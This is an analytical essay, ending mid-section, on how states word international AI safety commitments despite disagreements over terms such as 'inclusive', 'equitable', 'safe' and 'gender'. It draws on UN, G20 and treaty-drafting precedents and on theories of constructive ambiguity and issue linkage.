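# Wording International AI Safety Commitments When States Disagree About Values

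## Which words are disputed in AI agreements, and how such texts are negotiated

An international AI safety commitment is a promise between states about how they will build, test, use or supervise artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments have put such promises into summit declarations, United Nations resolutions, G20 statements and understandings between the United States and China. Few of these texts create legal duties, but their wording matters because negotiators copy it into later ones and officials quote it when they write domestic rules.

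States that want a commitment on AI safety often disagree about the wording that accompanies it. Terms such as "inclusive", "equitable" and "trustworthy" are value-laden, because their meaning depends on what one thinks is good or fair. Much of the usual AI vocabulary is ethics language, meaning wording about human rights, fairness, equality, sustainability, inclusion and the sharing of benefits. One way to avoid the disagreement is decoupling, which means agreeing on AI safety in a separate text without ethics language. It is hard to judge whether safety has enough content of its own for such a text, and what states lose by leaving ethics language out, partly because of how diplomats produce texts.

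### How a multilateral text is made

A chair, a host government or a lead sponsor circulates a "zero draft", and delegations send back mark-ups. The chair merges these and puts square brackets around any wording that at least one delegation refuses. Delegations then work to remove the brackets by deleting words, replacing them, or trading a concession in one paragraph for one in another. They rely heavily on "agreed language", which is wording copied from an earlier adopted text, because a state that has already accepted a phrase finds it awkward to reject it later. They also fight hard over small words because any wording they accept will reappear in later texts.

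In late 2025, states negotiating the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a long-running process on digital development, disagreed over a verb. The United Nations' *WSIS+20 Zero Draft* began with the General Assembly "reaffirming" the Pact for the Future, a 2024 text whose digital annex provides for a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. In its mark-up of 21 October, the United States replaced "Reaffirming" with "Recalling", which mentions a text without renewing support for it. The European Union kept "Reaffirming" in its own mark-up. By 13 December the wording had changed again. In the United Nations' fourth revision (2025), the Assembly welcomes the convening of the summit at which states adopted the Pact, so the approving verb applies to the meeting and no longer to the document. The drafts alone don't show whose pressure produced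 the change. Russia had tried to amend the Pact in 2024, so the United States was not the Pact's only critic.

The way states adopt a finished text depends on the forum. Under a consensus rule, they adopt it only if no party objects, so a single delegation can block it over one word. The G20, the UN climate conferences and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons all work this way. The General Assembly can decide by majority, but its members prefer to adopt texts "without a vote", though any member can request a recorded vote. Summit hosts often rely on endorsement instead. The host publishes a declaration and each government decides whether to add its name, so a refusal doesn't stop the text.

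A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law. A state with doubts about one clause can enter a reservation, a formal statement that excludes or modifies the clause's legal effect for that state, provided the reservation does not defeat the treaty's purpose. The declarations and resolutions common in AI diplomacy bind states only politically. A state that objects to part of one can issue an explanation of position, which records how it reads the text or which parts it rejects. The U.S. Mission to the UN's *Explanation of Position on the Commission on the Status of Women* (2025) opens in the customary way, by thanking the facilitators and stating that the United States "strongly supports protecting women and girls". Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, a record of the WSIS meeting, also lists a U.S. explanation of position on that meeting's outcome. An explanation of position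 lets a state dissent without breaking consensus, and the state can cite it if others later quote the text against it.

### "Shall" and "should" in the Paris climate agreement

Article 4.4 of the Paris climate agreement (2015) is the standard example of how much one verb can matter. In the final draft that the French presidency put before the closing session, developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while developing countries "should" step up their own efforts. American officials noticed the "shall" only hours before adoption. A legal duty to hold an emissions target would probably have required the Senate's consent, which President Obama had no prospect of getting. With "should", he could join on his own authority.

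Delegations had spent years balancing the duties of rich and poor countries, and renegotiating the article risked reopening everything else. The conference avoided this by treating "shall" as a drafting error. A secretariat official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference president, Laurent Fabius, brought down the gavel.

The swap removed the sentence's legal force without changing its policy. It also erased a difference in duty between developed and developing countries that many developing countries had wanted. AI texts rarely use "shall". G20 ministers in 2026 wrote "we aim to" and "we will seek to". Because so little legal force depends on the verbs, AI negotiators spend more of their effort on nouns and adjectives.

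### The 2024 baseline

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265, 2024) is the best measure of what states could once agree on. The United States led the resolution, and the draft of 11 March 2024 had 55 sponsors. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that more than 120 other states backed the text by the day of adoption. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March, according to its official record. The American representative introduced it as a chance to end poverty and "create a more equitable world", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

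The key passage, in the preamble, defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as those that are, among other things, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, protective of privacy, oriented to sustainable development and fully respectful of human rights. The American drafters thus made ethics language part of the definition of safety. They left every adjective in the list undefined and confined the text to the non-military domain, where agreement is easier to reach. One paragraph is more demanding and calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law.

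### Fairness and identity: inclusive, gender, diversity

Delegations use "inclusive" in at least three senses. One is about people and means that AI should serve women, disabled people, minorities and speakers of small languages. This sense appears in Resolution 78/265's call to "mainstream a disability, gender and racial equality perspective" and in a paragraph on the gender digital divide in the United Nations' second revised WSIS draft (2025).

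When developing countries call for inclusion in AI governance, they mostly mean the inclusion of states. In August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, said that "full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance was key. The European Union's speaker praised "inclusive exchanges", meaning a dialogue open to companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records both speeches.

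China also uses "inclusive" about states, partly with trade in mind. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) transcribes the Security Council debate of September 2025, in which China's vice foreign minister asked for an "open, inclusive, fair and non-discriminatory environment" for technology and, in the same passage, for an end to artificial technological barriers. An American negotiator has good reason to read this as a complaint about export controls on chips. Russia called the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris non-inclusive formats to which most developing countries were not invited. Its delegate added an objection that applies to most value-laden terms: if rules divide AI uses into responsible and irresponsible ones, a small group of countries will decide which is which.

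Since 2025, the United States has objected mainly to the sense that concerns people. An executive order of January 2025 instructs federal agencies to write "sex" and not "gender" in their policies and documents. On AI, the objection has come mainly from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who told the Security Council that "ideological fixations on social equity" were among the dangers to progress. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), delivered in New Delhi in February, he offered partner countries American models they could adapt to local languages and cultures "without embedded political orthodoxies". So he wants AI that fits many cultures but rejects the idea that an international text should prescribe how.

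### Environment and development: sustainable, equitable, digital divide

"Sustainable" also has two readings. One is environmental. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same Council debate that large models make massive demands on energy and water. The other reading is more common in UN texts and refers to the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, whose 17 goals cover subjects such as poverty and education. Resolution 78/265 includes "sustainable development" in its full title and ties it to all 17 goals.

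Developing countries use "equitable access" and closing the "digital divide" as claims to money, training, computing power and technology transfer. The Group of 77 told the Assembly in August 2025 that it had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks and that nobody should mistake this for giving up its core priorities, chiefly capacity-building. China also supports these terms and has made related offers, including 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy for developing countries.

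In an explanation of vote on an unrelated resolution in March 2025, the US delegation said that the United States rejected the 2030 Agenda and would no longer reaffirm it as a matter of course. In New Delhi, Kratsios explained the objection in relation to AI, saying that "obsessions, such as climate or equity" become excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization. He acknowledged that developing countries "are falling behind", and announced export finance and a volunteer corps to help them adopt American systems. The dispute over "equitable" is therefore less about whether a divide exists than about how to close it. The Group of 77 considers this a shared obligation, while the present US administration favors trade.

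UN texts have kept the wording despite the American objection. The December 2025 WSIS drafts reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda, though they demoted the Pact for the Future. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-Level Meeting on WSIS+20* reports that the adopted outcome keeps the reference to a "people-centered, inclusive" information society.

### Rights and political order: human rights, democracy, sovereignty

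The EU is the most consistent advocate of human rights wording. In August 2025, its speaker welcomed the UN's new AI bodies partly because AI affects "societies and human rights". Fewer states support the word "democracy". European ministers use it often in speeches, and the Council of Europe put it in the title of its 2024 AI convention. But it is absent from the definition in resolution 78/265, which had to be acceptable to states with all kinds of political systems.

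China seldom objects to rights as such. Its vice foreign minister asked that AI rest on respect for "human dignity, rights and interests" and on the "shared values of humanity", and warned against "drawing ideological lines". This wording allows for rights without implying that one political system protects them better. References to existing law seem to win agreement more easily than new principles. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a Council statement stressing that the use of AI must accord with international human rights law. Such statements need the agreement of all fifteen members, including China, Russia and the United States.

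The United States does not reject this phrase outright. In February 2026 the US representative listed human rights among the "core missions" to which the UN should return, but objected that the UN had involved itself in AI. Kratsios spoke to the Council about privacy and civil liberties as protected by US law. The administration accepts rights that a national constitution guarantees but resists having an international body apply them to AI.

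States invoke "sovereignty" for opposite ends, though hardly any oppose it. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejects all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". A month later the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" and held that governance must respect national sovereignty. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, invoked sovereignty in a speech that asked for a fair and inclusive international framework, and Russia asked for both respect for state sovereignty and a coordinating role for the UN. Smaller states see a body in which each has a vote as protecting their sovereignty against a few powerful countries and companies,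 while the Trump administration sees the same body as a threat to sovereignty.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. When it came to appoint the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States requested a vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The result is weak evidence of states' views on wording, because they were voting on people and institutions. Ukraine, for example, abstained because of a Russian nominee. The vote does show that almost no other government was willing to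 side with Washington against UN work on AI.

### The goal itself: safe, secure, trustworthy

Even the word "safe" is disputed. In New Delhi, Kratsios recalled that Vice President Vance had sought a year earlier in Paris to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", and argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks entrenches established companies, shuts developing countries out of the AI economy and, "in the name of safety", makes tyrannical control more likely. China has embraced the word, and its Council statement listed "peaceful use, safety and controllability" as basic principles. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that at talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, while Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

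Washington has no such objection to "secure." Its October 2025 statement on disarmament praised "secure, robust, and resilient" AI. "Trustworthy" remains in use because each side can define it differently. The EU has used it to mean lawful, ethical and robust AI since a set of expert guidelines in 2019. Kratsios treats trust as a condition for selling and adopting the technology, because people will not use what they do not trust.

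Translation complicates these disputes because Chinese has one ordinary word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for protection from a system's accidents or misbehaviour, and "security" for protection from adversaries who might, for instance, steal or tamper with a model. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean either one, or the protection of the state and public order, since "national security" is *guojia anquan*. In the Chinese title of resolution 78/265, the translators rendered "safe, secure and trustworthy" as *anquan, kekao he zhide xinlai*. *Kekao* means "reliable", so *anquan* alone has to cover both "safe" and "secure". If an American delegation deliberately strikes "safe" and keeps "secure", a Chinese reader may never notice the change.

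### What has changed since 2024

Two years after resolution 78/265, the United States held the G20 presidency and could again write the first draft. Before technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI, according to *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". Stan observed in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) that the US request was procedural, because the United States was asking others not to create bodies that could write rules and was proposing no rules of its own.

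The outcome was the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) presented as a "historic moment of unity". The text is non-binding and was agreed unanimously, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The ministers call themselves "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which leaves open whether every member attended. They also adopted a longer G20 ministerial statement and a set of G20 AI Prosperity Objectives (2026) on skills and work. The vocabulary has clearly changed since the 2024 resolution.

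| Matter | Resolution 78/265 (2024) | G20 texts (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | "secure, reliable, trustworthy" |
| Rights | "human rights and fundamental freedoms" | "fundamental freedoms" |
| Benefits | "inclusive and equitable access" | "widely shared" |
| Identity | "disability, gender and racial equality perspective" | "all our peoples" |
| Development | "all 17 Sustainable Development Goals" | "long-term growth and development" |
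| Authority | "global consensus" | "preserve national sovereignty" |

Several replacements keep half of an older phrase. "Fundamental freedoms" is the second half of the standard UN phrase "human rights and fundamental freedoms", and the Principles include Canada's "public trust" but not its "safety". The ministerial statement uses "inclusive" only for the making of technical standards. The comparison is limited, however, because the G20 ministers were writing about innovation and industry, a subject that invites less ethics language than a UN resolution on development does. Without the bracketed drafts, outsiders also cannot tell which words a delegation proposed and lost. The ministers still referred to the older vocabulary indirectly by acknowledging the G20 AI Principles of 2019, which include human rights, inclusive growth and sustainable development. Washington did not get everything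 it wanted, either. The new Principles tell governments to prefer existing sector rules, but they contain no promise to refrain from creating AI regulators, and they allow for "engagement in international discussions".

France, Germany, Brazil, China and other G20 members defend ethics language at the UN but let this text through. They may have thought the words were safe elsewhere, or that a non-binding statement was not worth a fight with the host. Ethics language now persists in UN texts over American objections but appears less in texts that the United States leads. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* dates the sharper break to the Security Council speech of September 2025 and notes that it departs from American positions under both Biden and the first Trump administration.

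"Governance" has also become a disputed word. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry speaks of the "process of global AI governance" as a good that others must not disrupt. That same month, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a regular dialogue about "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "AI". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Kratsios as writing at the time that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Countries can still reach agreement when they specify little. In November 2026 a senior Chinese official announced that members of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum to which both countries belong, had reached an important consensus in talks on AI and its safe use. Stan's *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use,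 China's Chen Xu says* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

### Three drafting techniques

When one side needs a word that another refuses, negotiators can keep it and accept fewer signatures. If they want both sides to sign, they have three main techniques. They can use deliberate ambiguity, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity, knowingly leaving the wording open so that each party can read it its own way. They can move the disputed matter to a separate track, which is a different agreement, protocol or forum. Or they can use narrow technical scope, limiting the commitment to acts or systems that a list, a measurement or a test can identify.

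## The case for leaving a disputed term undefined

Deliberate ambiguity requires less of the parties than a separate track or a narrow technical scope, because nobody has to give up a word. Its best defence comes from legal theory. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Cass Sunstein (1995) asked how judges who disagree about morality and politics still manage to decide cases together.

### Sunstein's argument

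Judges usually agree on the result and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without settling the deeper principle. Ordinary politics works similarly. One person supports a law to protect an endangered species because she thinks nature has value in itself, another because a rare plant may one day yield a medicine. If they had to agree on the reason first, they might never get a law.

Sunstein recommends that people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. He advises against looking for a general value that everyone shares and reasoning down from it, because general values are often what divides them.

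Agreeing is easier when nobody has to state reasons. A party who loses an argument over a narrow point loses only that point, and is not told that their religion or philosophy is wrong. Omitting reasons also saves time and leaves room to learn, because people can revise a narrow decision more easily than one they have derived from a grand theory. Sunstein adds that it lets very different people show each other respect.

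Suppose two governments both want developers to test whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen. One worries about terrorists and the other about its hold on public order. They can promise the same tests, and a preamble giving their reasons would only start an argument. The drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) is the usual historical example. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights, recalled that people with opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights so long as nobody asked them why.

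The argument works better for disputed reasons than for disputed words. In the pathogen case, the parties agree on a particular act without stating the principle behind it, whereas a text that calls for "inclusive" AI states a principle without specifying an act. Sunstein also recognizes this second kind of agreement, which is common in constitutions. People can adopt a guarantee of free speech, for example, while disagreeing about what it protects. But a constitution usually has courts to settle such disagreements, and an AI declaration has none.

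The case for leaving a term undefined is therefore strongest when the text also contains a clear duty. If states promise to run specified tests "in support of safe and inclusive AI", the quoted phrase leaves their disagreement about values unresolved, but it lets each government tell its public that the tests serve its own values. The ambiguity helps to secure signatures and barely weakens the promise.

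### An application to AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to a split among AI researchers. Some were mainly concerned with near-term harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, others with what far more capable systems might do later. Stix and Maas feared that officials would come to see the two camps as rival interest groups and discount both. They cited nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature. Their better model was the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals and contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

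They set two conditions for an incompletely theorized agreement. The disagreement must look intractable, at least in the time available, and both sides must share an urgent practical problem. They admit that urgency and intractability are judgements that others may contest.

Stix and Maas give four sample areas, which are norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protecting citizens from opaque manipulation. One researcher may want caution in publishing because criminals could exploit a language model, and another because she fears the open development of advanced systems in the long run, but both can support the same norm. Stix and Maas also expect such rules to last longer, because the rules need not depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

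Proponents of leaving a disputed term undefined concede that doing so carries serious risks. The resulting agreement can be brittle, because the parties have never worked out its limits and a new question may suddenly divide them. It is also a stopgap, and a community that settles early on one policy may cut short the conversation that would have led everyone to prefer another.

Stix and Maas's most important concession for treaty wording is that an agreement can be too vague. They contrast a certification scheme with named safety tests, which is a policy, with the statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development", which is only a principle. They consider an agreement that stops at the principle a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome, because it discourages people from debating the underlying disagreement and produces no action. They propose tying every agreement to a concrete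 policy. By that standard, the undefined adjectives in the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI are the wrong kind of ambiguity.

States are also harder to bring together than researchers. The two camps that Stix and Maas describe both want AI to go well and differ mainly in emphasis. But a government may like a vague word because it intends to do less than its partners expect.

### "Gender" in the Rome Statute

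The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains an ambiguous definition of “gender” that has had a long test in criminal law. The ICC tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Oosterveld (2014), in *Constructive Ambiguity and the Meaning of “Gender” for the International Criminal Court*, reconstructs the negotiations partly from her notes as a member of the Canadian delegation.

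The 1994 draft that negotiators began with did not contain the word "gender". Between 1996 and early 1998, sympathetic governments and a coalition called the Women's Caucus for Gender Justice got it into several articles. One made persecution on grounds of gender a crime against humanity. Another barred the court from discriminating by gender when applying the law.

The Holy See, a group of Arab states and several conservative North American organizations tried to remove the word "gender". Azerbaijan's delegate asked whether convicting someone of homosexual acts in a national court might now count as persecution. Opponents also called the word vague and hard to translate. They argued that it breached the principle of legality, under which people must be able to know in advance what the criminal law forbids. Supporters answered that UN texts had used "gender" for over a decade and that, unlike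 "sex", it covered the roles a society assigns to men and women as well as biology.

The supporters first proposed to leave "gender" more or less undefined. The 1995 UN women's conference in Beijing had done this, adding only a statement that the word had its ordinary, generally accepted meaning. The opponents refused. According to *The powers of silence*, a study of these negotiations, they prevailed by appealing to the clarity that criminal law requires. Negotiators therefore had to write a definition that was itself ambiguous. Neither side could impose its own, because the negotiating conference had agreed to vote only as a last resort, and the opponents, who were outnumbered, did not want a vote.

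The chair gave the problem to four delegations, Canada and Chile from the supporters and Qatar and Saudi Arabia from the opponents. Canada and Chile offered phrases such as "men and women and their roles in society", Qatar and Saudi Arabia wanted "the two sexes", and the group combined the two. The opponents then asked for a mention of the traditional family unit and for a closing sentence denying that there are more than two sexes. The supporters rejected both and suggested ending, as in Beijing, with a sentence tying the word to "accepted prior usage", which became "the above" under heavy time pressure.

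In the final text of Article 7(3), "gender" "refers to the two sexes, male and female, within the context of society". A second sentence adds that the term has no other meaning. The opponents got "the two sexes" and a closing sentence that seemed to fix that meaning. The supporters got "within the context of society", which they took to cover social roles, and they reasoned that a sentence which only repeated the definition could not narrow it. Both camps saw that the wording was ambiguous. Some conservative campaigners worried that "context of society" was a "loophole", while Rhonda Copelon of the Women's Caucus called it "outrageous" that supporters had needed a five-week battle to keep a word the UN already used.

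#### How officials read it afterwards

As of 2014, the court's judges had not analysed the definition in any ruling, but scholars had debated it at length. Many feminist lawyers read the clause narrowly and criticized it, and conservative writers then quoted them as evidence that the narrow reading was right.

Part of the confusion came from a chapter by Cate Steains, an Australian delegate, which stated that the second sentence was meant to exclude sexual orientation. Steains told Oosterveld in 2004 that an editor had inserted this claim without consulting her, and that the delegations had never agreed on whether to exclude it. When a text is deliberately left open, even a mistaken account of what its drafters meant can shape how people read it for years.

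The Holy See promoted the definition in other negotiations as proof that gender is biological. It got the wording into the outcome of the 2001 UN conference against racism but failed at the Council of Europe in 2011. Canada had accepted the phrase because it was open to interpretation, but the Holy See then used it as agreed language to support its own interpretation.

The ICC's prosecutor took the other side in a policy paper of June 2014, which quoted the definition and said that it "acknowledges the social construction of gender", including the roles and behaviours assigned to women and men. The paper also considered links between persecution and sexual orientation. It does not bind the judges, but in July 2025 they issued arrest warrants for two Taliban leaders for persecution on gender grounds, and counted among the victims people who did not conform to the Taliban's policy on gender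 identity or expression.

The supporters have thus largely got the reading they hoped for in 1998, mostly because the officials who applied the words shared their view. A different prosecutor could have used the same sentence to reach the opposite result. Oosterveld similarly concludes that ambiguity can serve a side well if the eventual interpreter already understands the issue deeply.

#### The draft convention on crimes against humanity

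The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that prepares draft treaties, has since written articles for a convention under which states would punish crimes against humanity in their own courts. The 2017 version copied the Rome definition of gender. The final 2019 version left the definition out because an "overwhelming number" of submissions had called it outdated, according to the United Nations' *Workshop on a convention on the prevention and punishment of crimes* (2024). ABILA (2026), the American Branch of the International Law Association, notes that the Commission considered no other proposed change to the Rome definition of these crimes on its merits. The Netherlands strongly supported the removal and wanted courts to develop the term's meaning through case law, according to a United Nations meeting record.

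So the camp that had accepted an ambiguous definition in 1998 now preferred no definition. Its opponents began to defend the Rome wording as clear. Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026) reports that some states called for a definition when a preparatory committee for the convention met in January 2026. In June the Holy See (2026) asked governments to restore the 1998 text for the sake of "legal certainty and clarity".

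C-Fam's *International Gender Crimes Coming from the UN*, the work of a campaign group that opposes the broader reading, names more states. By its account, Iraq argued on behalf of several Islamic countries that gender can only mean the two biological sexes. Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which had helped to write the compromise, joined that statement, while Canada wanted the definition dropped. These three had apparently moved no closer in twenty-eight years. But C-Fam's list is not a reliable guide to what governments will insist on. It includes Hungary among the states that wanted the Rome definition back, yet *Hungarian written comments to the ILC Draft Articles* proposes no definition of gender.

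An undefined "gender" would also work differently in the new convention. Under the Rome Statute, one prosecutor and one court interpret the word, and they could settle on a meaning over time. *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery* (Raman, 2026) stresses that the convention has no court of its own. It relies on each state's prosecutors and judges, so Dutch and Burundian courts could give the word different meanings indefinitely. Most AI texts lack even national courts to apply them.

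### Four kinds of ambiguity

Drafters can make a promise about testing advanced AI systems ambiguous by leaving a noun undefined, adding a vague qualifier such as "appropriate", not saying whether the text is binding, or adopting two language versions that differ.

| Kind | Sample clause | Two possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined noun | "Participants will ensure inclusion in the testing of advanced AI systems." | Laboratories in developing countries take part; or testers check that a system works equally well for women and minorities. |
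| Qualifier | "Participants will require appropriate testing of advanced AI systems before release." | A government institute does the testing; or the developer tests its own product. |
| Silence on legal force | "The two governments have agreed that developers will test advanced AI systems before release." (Both foreign ministers sign; no clause mentions legal status.) | A binding treaty; or a political understanding. |
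| Two language versions | English: "The parties will exchange the results of AI safety tests." Chinese: "双方将交换人工智能安全测试结果。" | Tests for accidents and misbehaviour; or, since *anquan* also means "security", tests for hacking or for threats to public order. |

A commitment that uses an undefined noun, such as "inclusion", leaves open what the parties are trying to achieve. This kind of commitment is the easiest to sign and the hardest to enforce, because almost any conduct fits some reading of the noun.

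A qualifier leaves open only how much a party must do. A state that requires no testing at all has broken the promise in the table, whatever "appropriate" means. Because qualifiers still require this minimum, they are the most useful of the four for safety commitments. States in the autonomous weapons talks argue over wording of the same type. Their weakness is that each government is likely to judge for itself what is appropriate.

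When governments don't specify whether a text is legally binding, a court may later rule in a way they didn't expect. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Qatar signed the minutes of a meeting about a territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never intended to conclude a treaty, but in 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes were a binding international agreement because of the commitments they recorded. Two governments that want an informal understanding on AI should state in the text that it is informal, unless they are content to let a court decide.

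Differences between language versions are sometimes accidental, but they have also helped rivals sign agreements. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations between Washington and Beijing, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses *chengren* (承认), which ordinarily means "recognize". Under international treaty law, equally authentic versions are presumed to mean the same thing, and interpreters should look for a reading that reconciles them. Where no court has jurisdiction, each side can keep quoting its own version. That may be tolerable for a statement about a territory's status, but it is riskier for an exchange of test results, where one party may send data on model misbehaviour and expect the same in return, while the other sends a report on network security. The US and Chinese texts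 of 2026 on AI also differ.

### The objection that ambiguity only postpones the quarrel

Critics of deliberate ambiguity argue that it solves nothing, because the parties will have the same quarrel later, perhaps under worse conditions. They can point to plenty of evidence in the history of Article 7(3). States are again arguing about whether and how to define "gender" in the new convention, and the same argument is taking place in other bodies. In March 2026 the UN Commission on the Status of Women rejected an American proposal to define the word as "men and women", according to WUNRN's *Washington Fails Once Again to Redefine ‘Gender’ at UN CSW 70 Gathering* (2026). Oosterveld, who is sympathetic to the 1998 compromise, accepts that it did not end the dispute it was supposed to settle.

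Defenders can answer that without the compromise, the Rome Statute might have contained no crime of gender persecution, because opponents had asked to delete the word "gender". The legality objection is also weaker outside criminal law. No one can be imprisoned for violating a summit declaration, so governments can tolerate more vagueness in an AI text than in a criminal statute.

The case for leaving a term undefined is stronger when the facts are changing fast. A definition of a "safe" AI system written this year would describe this year's systems, and states that had fought to get it would be reluctant to reopen it. Negotiators who wait can write a better definition once evaluators know more about which abilities are dangerous and which tests are reliable. On this view, postponement is sensible when the parties expect to learn something that would change what they write and the confusion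 in the meantime does little harm.

But learning helps only with disagreements that are partly about facts. The disagreement over "safe" is partly factual, at least in the technical sense of the word, and research could bring governments closer on what safety requires. Better evaluations won't settle whether rich countries owe poor ones a share of computing power, which is much of what divides Washington from the Group of 77 over "equitable". The dispute over "gender" was also about values. After 1998, the prosecutor's office changed hands and more governments accepted the broader view, but neither change was new evidence that could have persuaded the Holy See.

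Practice can also give a term meaning before states agree on a definition. In The Hague, a prosecutor with a published policy gradually defined what the drafters had left open. If an AI declaration leaves "safe" undefined, the companies that build the systems and the few governments able to test them will decide what it means. A state that has no such companies and cannot test the systems itself may find that its interpretation no longer matters by the time talks resume.

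## The case for putting disputed matters in a separate agreement

When a topic would keep an important state out of an agreement, negotiators can move the topic to a second text. The objecting state signs only the first, while the states that care about the topic sign both. Unlike deliberate ambiguity, this lets the willing states say exactly what they mean, because they no longer need the objector's consent.

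### Adding and subtracting issues

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the parties and the agenda of a negotiation as choices that can decide its result, whereas most studies of bargaining take them as given. He used a range of international cases to show that adding or subtracting an issue can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement, which is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Some changes to the agenda merely let a powerful party gain at the others' expense, for example by dropping the one subject on which it would have had to make a concession.

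Suppose states A, B and C are negotiating a duty to test AI models, together with a second issue. Each number is a state's gain or loss compared with having no agreement, and a state signs only if its total is above zero. The testing duty works only if all three sign, because developers could move to any state that stayed out.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: splitting helps** | | | |
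| Testing duty | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| Human rights clause | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| Both in one text | −1 | +5 | +4 |
| **Case 2: splitting hurts** | | | |
| Testing duty | +3 | +3 | −1 |
| Sharing of computing power | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| Both in one text | +2 | +2 | +2 |

In case 1, A rejects the single text, so the testing duty fails too. If the negotiators write two texts, all three states sign the testing duty, and only B and C sign the human rights clause. B still gains 5 and C still gains 4, while A now gains 3.

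In case 2, a single text leaves every state better off by 2. A and B agree to share computing power in exchange for C accepting the testing duty. If the negotiators split the text, C refuses the testing duty and A and B refuse to share computing power, so no state gains anything. The negotiators could use two documents if neither took effect without the other, but the two would then work as a single agreement.

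Case 1 also depends on the assumption, often false, that the human rights clause is worth as much to B and C without A. If most of the companies that build AI are in A, a clause that binds only B and C may achieve little.

Both cases appear in AI diplomacy. The American objection to "equity" looks like case 1, since the United States has not named anything it would accept in exchange for the word. The Group of 77's demand for training and technology looks more like case 2, because many developing countries have little else to gain from rules on advanced AI. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was also a trade across issues, in which the Soviet bloc accepted human rights wording in return for the recognition of borders it wanted.

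How much a lost trade matters depends on which states the agreement needs. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A bilateral agreement between them could cover most advanced development without offering the Group of 77 anything. A rule meant to stop developers from moving abroad would need many more signatures, and getting them would probably require granting some of what the Group wants.

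### The cybercrime convention and its protocol

The best-documented precedent is the Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, began drafting it in 1997 and opened it for signature in November 2001. Parties must outlaw acts such as hacking, computer fraud and child pornography, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States negotiated alongside the Council's members. American participation was especially valuable because so many internet companies and their data were in the United States.

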